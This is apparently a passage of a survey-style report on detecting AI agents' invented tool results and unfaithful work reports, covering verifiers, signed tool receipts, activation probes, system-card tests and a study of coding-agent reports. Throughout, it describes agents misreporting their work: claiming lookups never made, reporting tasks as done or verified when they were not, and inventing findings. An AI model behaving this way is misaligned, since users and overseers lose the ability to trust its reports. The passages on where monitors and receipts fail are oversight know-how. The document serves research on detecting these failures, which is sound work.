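ProvenanceGuard blocked 173 of 281 answers and sent them to a repair program, which rewrote them until they passed. In 144 of the 173, the program replaced the unverified content with a response that made no claim, and only the other 29 kept substantive content. ProvenanceGuard probably also blocked many sound answers, because it blocked 30% of the supported claims in the main test, and those claims came from answers with about nine claims each.

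### When the facts are right and the citations are wrong

In "deep research" systems, where several agents search the web, take notes and write a report, a sentence can also be supported without being attributed to its source. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, check each agent's sentences against the inputs that agent received. They call a sentence a hallucination if the inputs do not support it. If the sentence is supported, they then test whether the inputs had citations and whether the agent passed on all the necessary ones.

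In AI-Q, a research system from Nvidia, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as a supported sentence with an incomplete set of references. An evaluator who counted those citation mistakes as hallucinations would have more than tripled the orchestrator's hallucination count.

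The distinction also affects how to fix the problem. Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and, in a second change, gave it the original source passages instead of another agent's notes. These changes raised the share of claims supported by their citations by about 5 percentage points. The automatic labels are only moderately reliable, matching human labels on 76% of 50 sentences.

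### Verifiers that must cite a location

A judge that has the whole trace can give a verdict without showing where its evidence is. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a system that prevents this when checking whether an agent met a list of criteria. An investigator model uses small queries to search the trace and the final state of the agent's files and data. Whenever it finds something relevant, it must submit a claim, an evidence type and a locator that gives the exact location of the evidence.

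There are twelve evidence types, each with its own rules for the locator. Some of them would apply to the airline assistant like this:

| Evidence type | Required locator | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call present | The recorded call | The assistant called the flight tool |
| Tool call absent | The tool's name | The assistant never called the rebooking tool |
| Tool argument | The recorded call | The assistant searched for the wrong city |
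| Order of events | Exactly two events | The assistant looked up the fare before quoting it |
| Information in the trace | The recorded event | The tool returned no gate |
| Value in the final state | A path in the stored data | The booking lists one bag |
| Conflict between trace and state | A location in each | The tool reported success, but the booking did not change |

A separate verifier retrieves the content at the locator and rejects the claim if the location does not exist. It then runs a mechanical check where it can, such as comparing a stored value with the claimed one or checking the order of two events. To confirm that a tool call is absent, it checks every recorded call.

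Claims that need interpretation go to a faithfulness checker, a separate model call that receives only the claim and the cited content. Withholding the investigator's reasoning follows the same principle as Xu's least-privilege judging. If the checker rejects a claim, the investigator gets the reason and can try again. A final step accepts a verdict only if verified claims support it, and saves those claims and their locators with the verdict.

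In one of the paper's examples, an agent reports that it has updated a user's spending report. The investigator finds an Amazon total of $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the account data the agent had retrieved. Each figure has its own locator, so a person can confirm the mismatch without reading all 51 events in the trace.

Sanayei and colleagues compared Sauron with other verifiers on 637 pairs of records, where only one record in each pair contained an inserted fault. Autorubric is a judge with a single prompt, and Gandalf is an agent that inspects files and the final state. All the verifiers used GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is similar to Mohammadi's paired discrimination.

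| Verifier | Access to the trace | Faults detected | False alarms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | None | 51% | 68% | −0.17 |
| Gandalf | None | 52% | 43% | 0.09 |
| Gandalf | Full text | 74% | 7% | 0.67 |
| Autorubric | Full text | 84% | 13% | 0.71 |
| Sauron | Through queries | 97% | 2% | 0.95 |

Access to the trace mattered most, but the two verifiers with the full text still missed many faults. They did worst when the agent's claims conflicted with the final state. On those pairs, Autorubric flagged clean records far more often than faulty ones, a difference of −0.94, while Sauron scored 0.90.

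The independent check accounts for only a small part of Sauron's performance. In a separate test on 860 criteria, removing the trace lowered Sauron's F1 from 0.96 to 0.81, while removing the faithfulness checker lowered it to 0.93. Removing the mechanical checks changed nothing, because few claims were exact enough for them to apply and the model handled those well. They would apply more often to replies full of times, prices and codes. Letting the investigator read the whole trace raised F1 by 0.01 but tripled the cost, so the small queries mainly save money.

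Both tests used records from one agent, Claude Opus 4.8, working as a personal assistant. Sauron also relies on accurate records, and text that an agent writes into a file could still mislead the faithfulness checker.

A correct locator does not guarantee that the cited value answers the right question. To catch such errors, the verifier in *EviSearch* (2026), a system that extracts data from clinical trial reports, reads the cited page and writes its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one. A verifier that first answered "When does the flight leave?" from the tool result would get 14:20 and then reject 16:35, even though both times appear in the same record.

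The assistant can also supply the locators itself. In *TRACER*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a model that answers questions about images using tools. For every sentence it writes, the model records the tool call and passage it relied on, and whether the sentence quotes, condenses or draws an inference from that passage. A verifier checks that the call exists, that the passage is genuine and that the stated relation holds. During reinforcement learning, the model received no reward if any record failed these checks or the answer was wrong. Its traceability score was 77.5% after ordinary training on examples and rose to 93.6% after reinforcement learning.

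A model could still reach an answer some other way and then find a passage that fits it. To keep such cases out of the training examples, Yu and colleagues removed each cited passage and ran the example again. If the answer and its citations stayed the same, they discarded the example.

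## Detection from execution records and from the model's internal state

An assistant can claim a lookup that it never made, which leaves a checker with no tool result to compare with the claim. A record of the assistant's tool calls would expose the false claim. The model's internal activations and the variation among its answers can provide weaker evidence.

### Lookups that never happened

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) looked for such claims in the records of 13 agents that used simulated tools for tasks such as checking the weather or a patient's medication. A run counted as fabricated tool use if the answer stated a result or action that could only have come from a tool, but no tool had returned anything. The table covers eight of the 13 agents.

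| Agent | Runs with a tool call | Fabricated tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 42.5% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 5% | 38.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 60% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 14.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 99% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0.0% |

These rates are lower bounds, because the rule missed about a third of the cases that a judge flagged. They also depend heavily on the software that ran the agents, which let a model write a tool call and a final answer in the same response, then accepted the answer without running the call. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model got no tool result. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software but in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls. All the models are old, so the figures are a poor guide to current assistants,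 but the software fault could affect any model.

Fabricated tool use is easy to miss when only the answer is checked. Gemini-2.0-Flash got 63.4% of tasks right when Gurram matched words in its answers with a reference text, but 5.6% when a program checked its tool calls, their arguments and the returned values. Human annotators also missed fabrications. Three of them judged a sample of answers against descriptions of the tasks, and their majority disagreed with the program on 18 answers. In eight of those, the agent had called no tool but described a plausible result.

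### What a log has to contain

Catching an invented gate after a real lookup requires a record of what the tool returned, which many logs leave out. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a shared format for recording what AI software does, recommends logging each tool's name but makes arguments and results opt-in because they may contain sensitive information. With the default settings, the airline's log would show that the flight tool ran without an error, but not that the gate field was empty.

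The log should also record the arguments the tool received, which may differ from those the model wrote. In a second experiment, Gurram intercepted each agent's first call and replaced one argument with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester for London. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. If the log kept only the model's request, it would show a request for London followed by Manchester's weather, and a reader could not tell why they differed.

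Checking answers against a complete log can still fail if the rule is poor. Gurram tested a monitor that withheld any answer containing a number that no tool had returned. For GPT-4o-mini, only 24% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 56% of all its answers, so withholding answers at random would have worked better. The rule failed partly because it treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported figures.

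### Tool receipts

Anyone who can edit a log can falsify it. A tool receipt is a log entry with a cryptographic signature, which makes later changes detectable. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes a design in which the software around the model runs each tool and signs the receipt with a key that the model never sees. The model therefore can't forge a receipt for a call that did not happen.

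| Field | Example or content | In the signature formula |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt ID | A unique identifier | Yes |
| Tool name | email_search | Yes |
| Input hash | A fingerprint of the arguments | Yes |
| Output hash | A fingerprint of the full result | Yes |
| Result count | 3 | No |
| Extracted facts | Sender: Alice | No |
| Time of the call | A timestamp in milliseconds | Yes |
| Duration | 150 ms | No |

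A hash is a short code computed from data, and even a small change to the data produces a different code. Basu writes that changing the result count would invalidate the signature, but the published formula leaves out both the count and the extracted facts. The check relies on these two fields, so a developer who adopts the design should sign them too.

The check has three steps:

1. The software runs the tool, stores the receipt, and gives the model the tool result and the receipt's ID.
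2. The model writes its reply and tags each claim with a receipt ID and a type, such as direct tool output, inference or absence. Basu takes the types from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which classified sources of knowledge.
3. A program finds the receipt, verifies the signature and applies a test for that type. A count must match the recorded count, "no emails found" requires a count of zero, and an inference requires only that its premises appear among the facts.

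In the airline example, the extracted facts would include 14:20 and 23 kg but no gate, so "gate B7" would fail the check even if the model cited a genuine receipt.

To test the system, Basu planted one of six kinds of error in each of 1,200 replies and left another 600 clean. The replies were in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish. The last column gives the results of a different method, which runs the same question through the model twice and flags claims that differ between the two answers.

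| Planted error | Caught with receipts | Caught by comparing two answers |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% | 38% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% | 52% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% | 41% |
| Inference presented as fact | 82.3% | 55% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% | 35% |
| A source the agent never opened | 78.4% | 48% |

Basu reports that receipts caught 91% of errors overall and raised false alarms on 4% of clean replies. But the six kinds of error are equally common in the test, so the overall rate should equal the average of their individual rates, which is 87%. Nearly 6% of invented tool calls also went undetected, which is odd because looking up a nonexistent receipt should always fail. At either overall rate, if 5% of replies contained an error, only about half of the flagged replies would contain one.

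The system relies on the model to tag its claims correctly. Models left the tags out of 8% to 15% of replies, in which case the system treats the whole reply as ungrounded. A model could also label an inference as direct tool output. The planted errors are mostly clear-cut swaps. The receipts would be less effective at detecting misleading paraphrases, because a paraphrase can mislead without contradicting any extracted fact.

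### What a receipt proves

A valid receipt proves that the key holder recorded a particular call and result, but not that the reply represents the result fairly. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested these two properties separately in *Actions with Receipts*. Their receipts tie a claim to an exact passage in a source and to the events that led to the reply. They tampered with valid receipts in nine ways, such as changing a quotation or reordering events, and their verifier rejected all 144 altered receipts. But it accepted all 16 misleading claims that shared enough words with the cited passage, because its simple test for support required only half of a claim's words to appear there.

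A stricter test that also looked for conflicts between claim and passage wrongly accepted 7% of unsupported claims in a larger set, compared with 32% for the word-overlap test. The improvement came entirely from comparing the texts better, since the receipt was the same. A receipt gives a text-comparison checker reliable evidence but doesn't replace the checker.

Receipts can't establish that the tool's report is true either. Maxwell (2026) points out in *Epistemic Guard* that a server that falsely reports success will get a validly signed receipt.

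A missing receipt is good evidence that no call took place only if every call passes through the signing software. Maxwell puts that software in a separate process between the agent and its tools. If the agent can also run commands directly or has a built-in web tool, it can look something up without leaving a receipt, and a true statement about that lookup will seem invented.

Maxwell also shows how hard it is to match receipts to ordinary prose. The system looks for statements that an action has been completed, such as "I sent the email", and then for a receipt of a successful call with the same action and target. In 60 live runs, many with deliberately provoked failures, it flagged 25 of the 26 replies with unsupported claims but also 13 of the 34 sound ones. Seven of those false alarms were honest reports of failed attempts, and the other six involved tool names that the program didn't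 recognise. Without the receipts, it would have flagged 24 of the sound replies. Maxwell founded the company behind the software. The system checks claims about actions, not retrieved values such as a gate.

Who signs a receipt matters most to outsiders. In Basu's design, the same secret key creates and verifies a signature, so anyone able to check a receipt could also forge one. Maxwell uses a private key for signing and a public key for checking, so an outsider can verify receipts without being able to make them. The operator could still sign a false record. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, partly addresses this by marking whether the agent's own process or a separate executor reported a result. *Notarized Agents* (2026) goes further by having the service that receives the call sign the receipt and submit it to a log that the agent's owner can check. If another company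 ran the flight database, the airline could not change such a receipt without detection.

Receipts also vary in how much they reveal. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) proposes a draft format that stores only hashes of a tool call's input and output. An evaluator can use the output hash to confirm that a tool result supplied later is the original, but can't recover the result from the hash. Both the agent and the party that delegated the call can sign the receipt. According to the draft, two valid signatures don't rule out collusion or show that the recorded execution was correct.

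### Agreement among repeated answers

An older approach needs no record of calls. Researchers ask a model the same question several times, on the theory that it will repeat an answer it knows and vary one it has guessed. Semantic entropy, a measure that researchers introduced in 2023, groups the answers by meaning, so that "14:20" and "twenty past two in the afternoon" count as the same answer. In its simplest form, with pᵢ as the share of answers in group i:

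semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

Suppose the model answers ten times and names gate B7 in four answers, C2 in three, A11 in two and D4 in one. The entropy is 1.28, which suggests that the model is guessing. If all ten answers name B7, the entropy is zero.

If an evaluator can rerun the model with the original tool result, this method can separate conversations that look identical to a judge without the trace. If the tool returned gate B7, nearly every new answer should name B7. If the gate field was empty, the model will probably invent different gates across reruns, unless it tends to guess the same one.

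The method fails when every answer draws on the same wrong result. If the airline's tool puts the arrival time in the departure field, all ten answers will give 16:35 and the entropy will be zero. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is after reading the result, and a clear result leaves little uncertainty even when it is wrong. *FinVeriQA* found this pattern in a test with altered company filings.

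Repeating the lookup as well helps only if the fault varies between runs. It might catch an agent that sometimes searches for the wrong city, but not a tool that always returns outdated data. An evaluator also can't count on the agent to notice the problem in some of the runs. In Gurram's experiment with wrong arguments, 286 tasks went from right to wrong, and in 157 of them the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument.

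Basu's comparison of two answers caught 45% of the planted errors but also wrongly flagged 12% of clean replies, since even sound answers vary. This is a weak test of the method because Basu inserted the errors into finished replies. Errors a model makes itself may be more likely to appear in both answers, which would make them harder to catch.

### A probe inside the model

Each layer of a language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as the model processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from these activations. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, trained probes to predict whether an agent would claim success in its final report when it had not completed the task as asked.

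At every step of a run, MCAIR reads the activations of one layer at the last token of the model's input, just before the model writes anything. It joins three vectors into one:

z = [first step; weighted average of the last few intermediate steps; final step]

The average covers two or three steps and gives later ones more weight. A logistic regression then turns z into a probability between 0 and 1:

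risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w · z + b))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The layers that worked best were mostly in the middle or later part of the model.

To create labelled reports, Xu and colleagues built tasks that an agent could not complete as requested, for instance because the file reader was broken or the document to download did not exist. Annotators therefore only needed to read the final report. They labelled it honest if it disclosed the failure or the use of a substitute source, and unfaithful if it implied success. For example, they counted "N/A" as honest but a 0 that looked like a real count as unfaithful. For a second group of tasks with working tools, the researchers kept only successful runs and labelled them all faithful. Across three open models, this gave 940 unfaithful reports, 839 honest reports of failure and 1,431 successes.

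This label differs from hallucination. An agent is labeled unfaithful if it silently answers from a web page instead of the requested file, even if the page supports every claim. It is still labeled faithful if it completes its task but invents a detail in the report.

The table compares the probe with DeepSeek-V3.2 used as a judge. The judge read the final report and the last 30% of the run, which worked about as well as giving it the full run.

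| Agent | F1, judge | F1, MCAIR | AUROC, judge | AUROC, MCAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

The mix of tasks inflates these scores. Every unfaithful report comes from an impossible task, while most faithful ones come from tasks that succeeded. On the full dataset, a detector that recognised every impossible task but couldn't tell honest reports from misleading ones would have an F1 of 0.69 and an AUROC of 0.82. MCAIR beats both figures, so it detects something about honesty, but part of its score comes from spotting failed tasks.

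The probe's predictions may also depend on the kind of request. The first vector is taken before the agent has done anything, so it can reflect only the task and the instructions. Removing it lowered the F1 for Qwen3-8B from 0.80 to 0.69, while removing the intermediate steps made almost no difference.

### Correction and transfer

MCAIR can also intervene during a run. When the risk exceeds 0.5, it instructs the agent to check whether it obtained the required evidence and to disclose any failure or substitute source. It does the same before the final report goes to the user. The table gives the share of unfaithful reports on impossible tasks under three prompts.

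| Agent | Prompt | Without MCAIR | With MCAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | Urges the agent not to give up | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| Gemma3-12B | Neutral | 57.9% | 19.3% |
| Gemma3-12B | Asks for honesty about failures | 37.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Urges the agent not to give up | 80.9% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Neutral | 73.6% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Asks for honesty about failures | 33.1% | 9.8% |

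The average drop is 40.6 percentage points. It is unclear how much of this is due to the probe, because Xu and colleagues did not compare MCAIR with giving every agent the same self-check instructions. All the tasks in this experiment were impossible, so the results don't show how often the correction would make an agent wrongly deny completing a task. The results for the status line for failed lookups have the same limitation.

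The probes transferred well to prompts they had not seen in training, with an AUROC of about 0.90 or more, but less well to new kinds of task. The Qwen3-8B probe trained without web searches had an AUROC of 0.50 on them, which is chance. Adding four labelled examples for each prompt and type of outcome raised it to 0.84. Each model also needs its own probe, since activations in one model don't correspond to those in another.

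### Access for an outside evaluator

MCAIR computes the risk score in less than a millisecond, while a judge takes one to three seconds. But for anyone outside the company that runs the assistant, access is a bigger obstacle than speed.

| Method | Access needed | Open to an outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the visible conversation | Text only | Yes |
| Repeating the whole conversation | An account with the assistant | Yes, but each run makes a new lookup |
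| Resampling with the original tool result | The trace and the same model and instructions | Only with the operator's help |
| Checking a log | Calls, arguments and full results | If the operator exports them |
| Checking receipts | Receipts, a key for checking, and the results behind any hashes | If the operator supplies them, preferably with public-key signatures |
| Probing activations | Model weights or the developer's cooperation, plus labelled runs | Mainly for open-weight models |

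With text alone, an evaluator can use only the first two methods, and neither can reliably distinguish a retrieved gate from an invented one. A log with complete tool results is the most useful thing to request from an operator. Signatures are worth the extra work when the evaluator has reason to suspect someone might alter the log, and they offer the most protection when the service behind the tool signs the results.

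A probe still requires these records, because someone has to know what happened in each training run to label it. A developer who moves the probe to a new kind of task needs new labels. The probe's main advantage is that it can flag a reply before the user reads it, which makes it more useful to a developer running an open-weight model than to an outside evaluator.

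## Evidence from systems in use

Some AI companies publish tests of their models and reviews of how their own staff use them. Researchers have also studied sessions that programmers agreed to share, which lets outsiders compare real replies with the underlying records.

### Anthropic's input hallucination test

AI developers often release a new model with a system card, which reports how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a test of "input hallucinations" with two sets of 500 prompts. In the first set, the user asks the model to run code, read a file or query a database, but the model has no tool for this. In the second, the prompt refers to something missing, such as a file the user didn't attach or an earlier conversation that never took place. An honest model admits that it lacks the tool or asks for the missing material.

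Each prompt is a single message that Anthropic selected, so the test doesn't measure how often users encounter the problem. The model has no tools, so any tool output in its reply must be invented, and a judge doesn't need a trace to detect it. The test therefore covers an airline assistant that names a gate without looking it up, but not one that looks it up, finds the gate field empty, and makes up a gate.

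Anthropic's staff read the replies and found that earlier models had often written out a fake tool call and a fake result, as if they had really queried a database. A user could easily mistake such text for a log.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, gives the share of prompts on which each model did not hallucinate.

| Model | Unavailable tool | Missing reference |
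|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 85% | 94% |
| Opus 4.7 | 89% | 92% |
| Opus 4.8 | 95% | 91% |
| Mythos 5 | 87% | 82% |

The scores do not improve steadily from model to model. Mythos 5, the newest and most capable of the four, hallucinated on 18% of the missing references, twice as often as Opus 4.8. Anthropic attributes this to Mythos 5 being more likely to attempt an answer, which also helped it answer more factual questions correctly. The two-point gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview on unavailable tools could be due to chance. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic has since released.

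The older Opus 4.6 scored lower than the others on unavailable tools, but this is weak evidence of progress because Anthropic built the test set from prompts on which Opus 4.6 had hallucinated. Suppose two models each invent tool output on 10% of a large pool of prompts, but on different prompts. If a tester keeps only the prompts that the first model failed, the first model will do badly on that set and the second will do well, even though they are equally reliable across the whole pool.

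Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, omits this test from its honesty section. It uses "input hallucination" for a different measure, closer to the invented gate, which covers misrepresenting files, tool outputs or the user's earlier messages. An investigator model puts the tested model through about 4,100 simulated sessions, and a judge model scores each one. Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs significantly less than earlier models. However, the judge scores every session on almost every measure, even where the problem could hardly arise, so Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models. Anthropic also warns that simulated sessions may not unfold like real ones, and that the audit includes few very long conversations and few in languages other than English.

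### Anthropic's own use of Mythos 5

The June card also reports on real work. Anthropic took 886 day-to-day uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5 by its own staff and had Claude search the transcripts for clear problems. Claude then grouped similar problems together. Three of the groups concern unsupported claims:

- In 41 uses (4.6%), the model presented an unverified guess as fact.
- In 16 uses (1.8%), it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't.
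- In 3 uses (0.3%), it invented important details that it had never observed.

One of the three invented claims came from a search for security flaws. The model opened a test session to find out whether two stored credentials with the same name could be confused, but it did nothing in the session. It then reported as a finding that they could be. When the user asked whether there was any proof, the model checked the session's record and found no events.

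In another case, an engineer asked the model to watch a software release for problems. The model searched for only one type of error and reported "no error signal at all" while 77,000 errors of another type built up. As with an empty flight search, the result supported only the claim that the type it searched for had not appeared.

These counts depend on what Claude recognised as a problem, and its instructions covered only clear problems. The users were Anthropic staff, many of them engineers who could question and check a doubtful answer.

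### Work reports by coding agents

A coding agent edits files, runs tests and then reports what it did. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared such reports with the records of the work. They used SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions from public software projects whose developers had agreed to log them.

To estimate how common the problem is, the researchers drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each session that contained any. They removed texts that were out of scope or hard to classify, which left 435 reports. One author labelled the claims in each report against the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another checked the labels. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established. The lack of a test did not by itself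 make a claim unfaithful.

By this standard, 162 reports (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of these, 62 contained one, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more.

Yang and colleagues used a second sample to find out what kinds of false claims agents make. It contained cases in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They could classify 339 such claims.

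| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "All changes are in place", although some controls on the page were unchanged |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | 14 pending tasks, although the directory listing showed ten |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | One audio component named as the cause of silence, although no test had isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The new version is "deployed and healthy", based on a check of the old version |

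The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories.

In one case, an agent overstated its success in updating a pull request, a proposed code change that others review before it joins the shared code. The pull request conflicted with newer code, so the agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests successfully, uploaded the result and reported "Done." The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts and questioned the report. The agent tried uploading again under the expected name, but the pull request did not change. It then found that it had been uploading to the project's main repository, while the pull request drew on the contributor's own copy. It uploaded the merged code to that copy and confirmed that the conflicts were gone.

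The merge, the tests and the upload were all real. A checker that searched the trace for "225" would have found it and passed the report. To catch the error, the checker would have had to compare the upload's destination with the one the user wanted.

The 37% is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents invent tool results. Many of the false claims in the second sample were wrong conclusions about what code would do, based on files the agent had really edited. Misreported observations and misattributed evidence are closer to the invented gate, and together they make up about a fifth of that sample.

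Yang and colleagues also built a checker, FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra and looks for the four categories in turn. They compared it with the same model when it was only asked to find unfaithful claims. Both received the full report and the records that preceded it. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the randomly sampled reports.

| Method | Unfaithful claims found | Flags that were correct |
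|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87% | 91% |
| Plain request | 60% | 79% |

These figures imply that about 484 of the 2,356 claims (21%) were unfaithful, well below the rate per report. At these rates, the share of flags that were correct is more realistic than it would be in a test set where half the records are faulty. The main doubt is independence, because the same team wrote the categories, the labels and the detector.

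Some disagreements were matters of judgment. In one report, the agent stated that installing a software package had created a certain file. The file had been missing before, and the installation, which normally creates it, had succeeded. The annotators accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards.

### Three rates for similar behaviour

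Anthropic's September card describes a third source of data on false reports, a classifier that flags training episodes in which the model's final report contradicts what the model did. Anthropic designed it to flag only clear cases. On training tasks that several models shared, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1.

| Records | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training episodes of Mythos 5.1 | Final report clearly contradicts the actions | 0.18% |
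| 886 internal uses of Mythos 5 | Clear case of work reported as done or verified when it wasn't | 1.8% |
| 435 reports from SWE-chat | Any claim that the records contradict or do not establish | 37% |

The highest rate, 37%, is about 200 times the lowest, 0.18%. Some of the gap may be real, since the models and tasks differ, but the standards for counting differ too. The first two counts include only clear cases that a model noticed, while in the third, people checked each report claim by claim and counted overstatements. A reader's impression of how far to trust an agent's report would depend heavily on which rate they saw.

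### Claims that the records cannot confirm

A claim can be unsupported without being invented. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) found this in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* when they checked human support staff's replies to questions about a referral programme, in which customers earn bonuses for inviting friends. The team wanted to train an AI agent on these replies and first tested whether the agent could have verified them.

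Walker, a checking agent based on GPT-5.2, split 2,760 old replies into 8,680 factual claims and compared each one with the company's knowledge base and the recorded results of the tools the AI agent would use. It found full support for 74.8% of the claims. The other 2,190 or so fell into three groups.

| What the records lacked | Claims |
|---|---|
| Complete, unambiguous data about the customer's case | About 1,130 |
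| A general rule or instruction | About 580 |
| Guidance on service decisions, such as whether staff can reconsider one | About 480 |

In one reply, a staff member said a status update takes 96 hours. Walker found no such rule. An editor later added to the knowledge base that the status changes within 96 hours after the customer meets all the conditions. An evaluator who treated missing evidence as proof of fabrication would have marked this correct answer as fabricated. The team's manual review suggested that staff errors affected at most about 5% of the examples they inspected.

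Walker also made mistakes, partly because Stoianov and colleagues had tuned it to miss as few gaps as possible. On 100 examples, 66% of the gaps it flagged were real, and it found 90% of the real ones. If those rates held for the whole set, about 1,600 claims (18%) would lack full support, rather than 25%.

The lesson applies only partly to AI assistants. A staff member can open another internal system or remember what a colleague said, but a language model has only its training and the text it receives. If the evaluator has all of that text and a gate number is not in it, the model was not given that number. If the log is incomplete, the claim may be impossible to check, as with free rebooking in the airline example.

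Training an assistant on such replies can also teach it to hallucinate. Stoianov and colleagues tried two versions of a training reward that combined support from the agent's evidence and agreement with staff replies. A judge flagged 39.1% of the agent's answers when the reward counted agreement with every staff claim, and 32.5% when it counted only agreement with the claims that Walker had verified.

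The company then deployed an improved version. Professional assessors reviewed 800 live conversations for each of two models and checked the facts in the answers against the agent's documents and tool results. They found unsupported claims in 5.0% of answers from a model trained to imitate GPT-5.5 and in 0.6% of answers from the final model, whose training directly rewarded supported claims.

In an earlier test on 500 recorded conversations, the final model had a higher hallucination rate, 8.6%. That test used harder requests, which the previous bot had passed to staff, and it also counted broken response rules. The final model's rate also varied across four judge models, from 1.5% with Kimi K3 to 9.5% with GPT-5.2. All four ranked the final model above the imitator, so the ranking is more reliable than any single rate.

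### What users see and whether they check it

An assistant can show only its reply, add links to its sources, or list its tool calls in a panel the user can open. Links help only if the user follows them, and the web-search tests in *HALLUHARD* showed that even when a cited page is real, it often doesn't support the claim.

Coding agents are moving towards showing users less of their work. According to Yang and colleagues, agents that run in the cloud return a report or a pull request instead of a live record of their steps. Developers often read only the report before accepting the work. Some people now program by describing what they want in ordinary language and barely review the code. A later agent that continues the task relies on the earlier agent's notes, so a false claim can pass from one session to the next.

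Some developers check an agent's work. Yang and colleagues cite interviews with developers who used change summaries to oversee it, and a study in which developers asked agents to run code and explain their edits. Neither finding shows how often people look at the underlying tool results.

In the cases Yang and colleagues describe, users mostly noticed an error because something still didn't work. One user restarted a server and got the same error messages, and another tried a plugin that was supposed to start normally, but it hung. In another case, the agent reported 14 pending tasks, and the user, who knew there had been six, asked how the number had jumped. The agent counted again and got ten. The user might not have questioned a smaller error, such as a count of 11.

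Correcting these errors typically took three more messages from the user and nearly six minutes of recorded agent activity, measured from the first false report to the end of the repair. The slowest tenth of cases took more than half an hour, not counting the time users spent reading and typing.

Programmers can at least run the code an assistant gives them, but a customer who asks when a bonus will arrive has no similar way to check the answer. A traveller who is told "gate B7" may find out whether that is right only at the airport.

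### Which errors enter the record

Incident reports include only errors that someone noticed. The second sample of Yang and colleagues includes a false claim only if a user noticed it and challenged it, and the agent then admitted it. Broken software is easy to notice, which may be one reason overstated success makes up 69% of that sample. A wrong but plausible figure that causes no visible failure, like the archive assistant's wrong scan number, would rarely be included.

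Dividing complaints by the total number of conversations does not give the error rate. If a support desk receives 30 complaints about invented deadlines in 10,000 conversations, the rate of invented deadlines is not 0.3%, because customers who believed the deadline had no reason to complain. A random sample, such as the 435 work reports, avoids this problem, but only for the population it comes from. SWE-chat covers public projects whose developers chose to log their sessions, and sessions with abandoned work may have left no log. Results may differ for private company code.

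Tests that developers run on their own models have other biases. The company picks the prompts and the judge and decides which results to publish. In the September audit, the judge was Mythos 5, an earlier model from the same company. The prompts also often come from past failures, as with the unavailable-tool set. In June, Anthropic reported a similar test that used coding sessions in which the original model had misled the user in its summary. Earlier Claude models failed to mention the problems in more than half of these sessions. Such sets can show whether a new model still has a known fault, but their percentages don't measure how often the fault occurs in everyday use.
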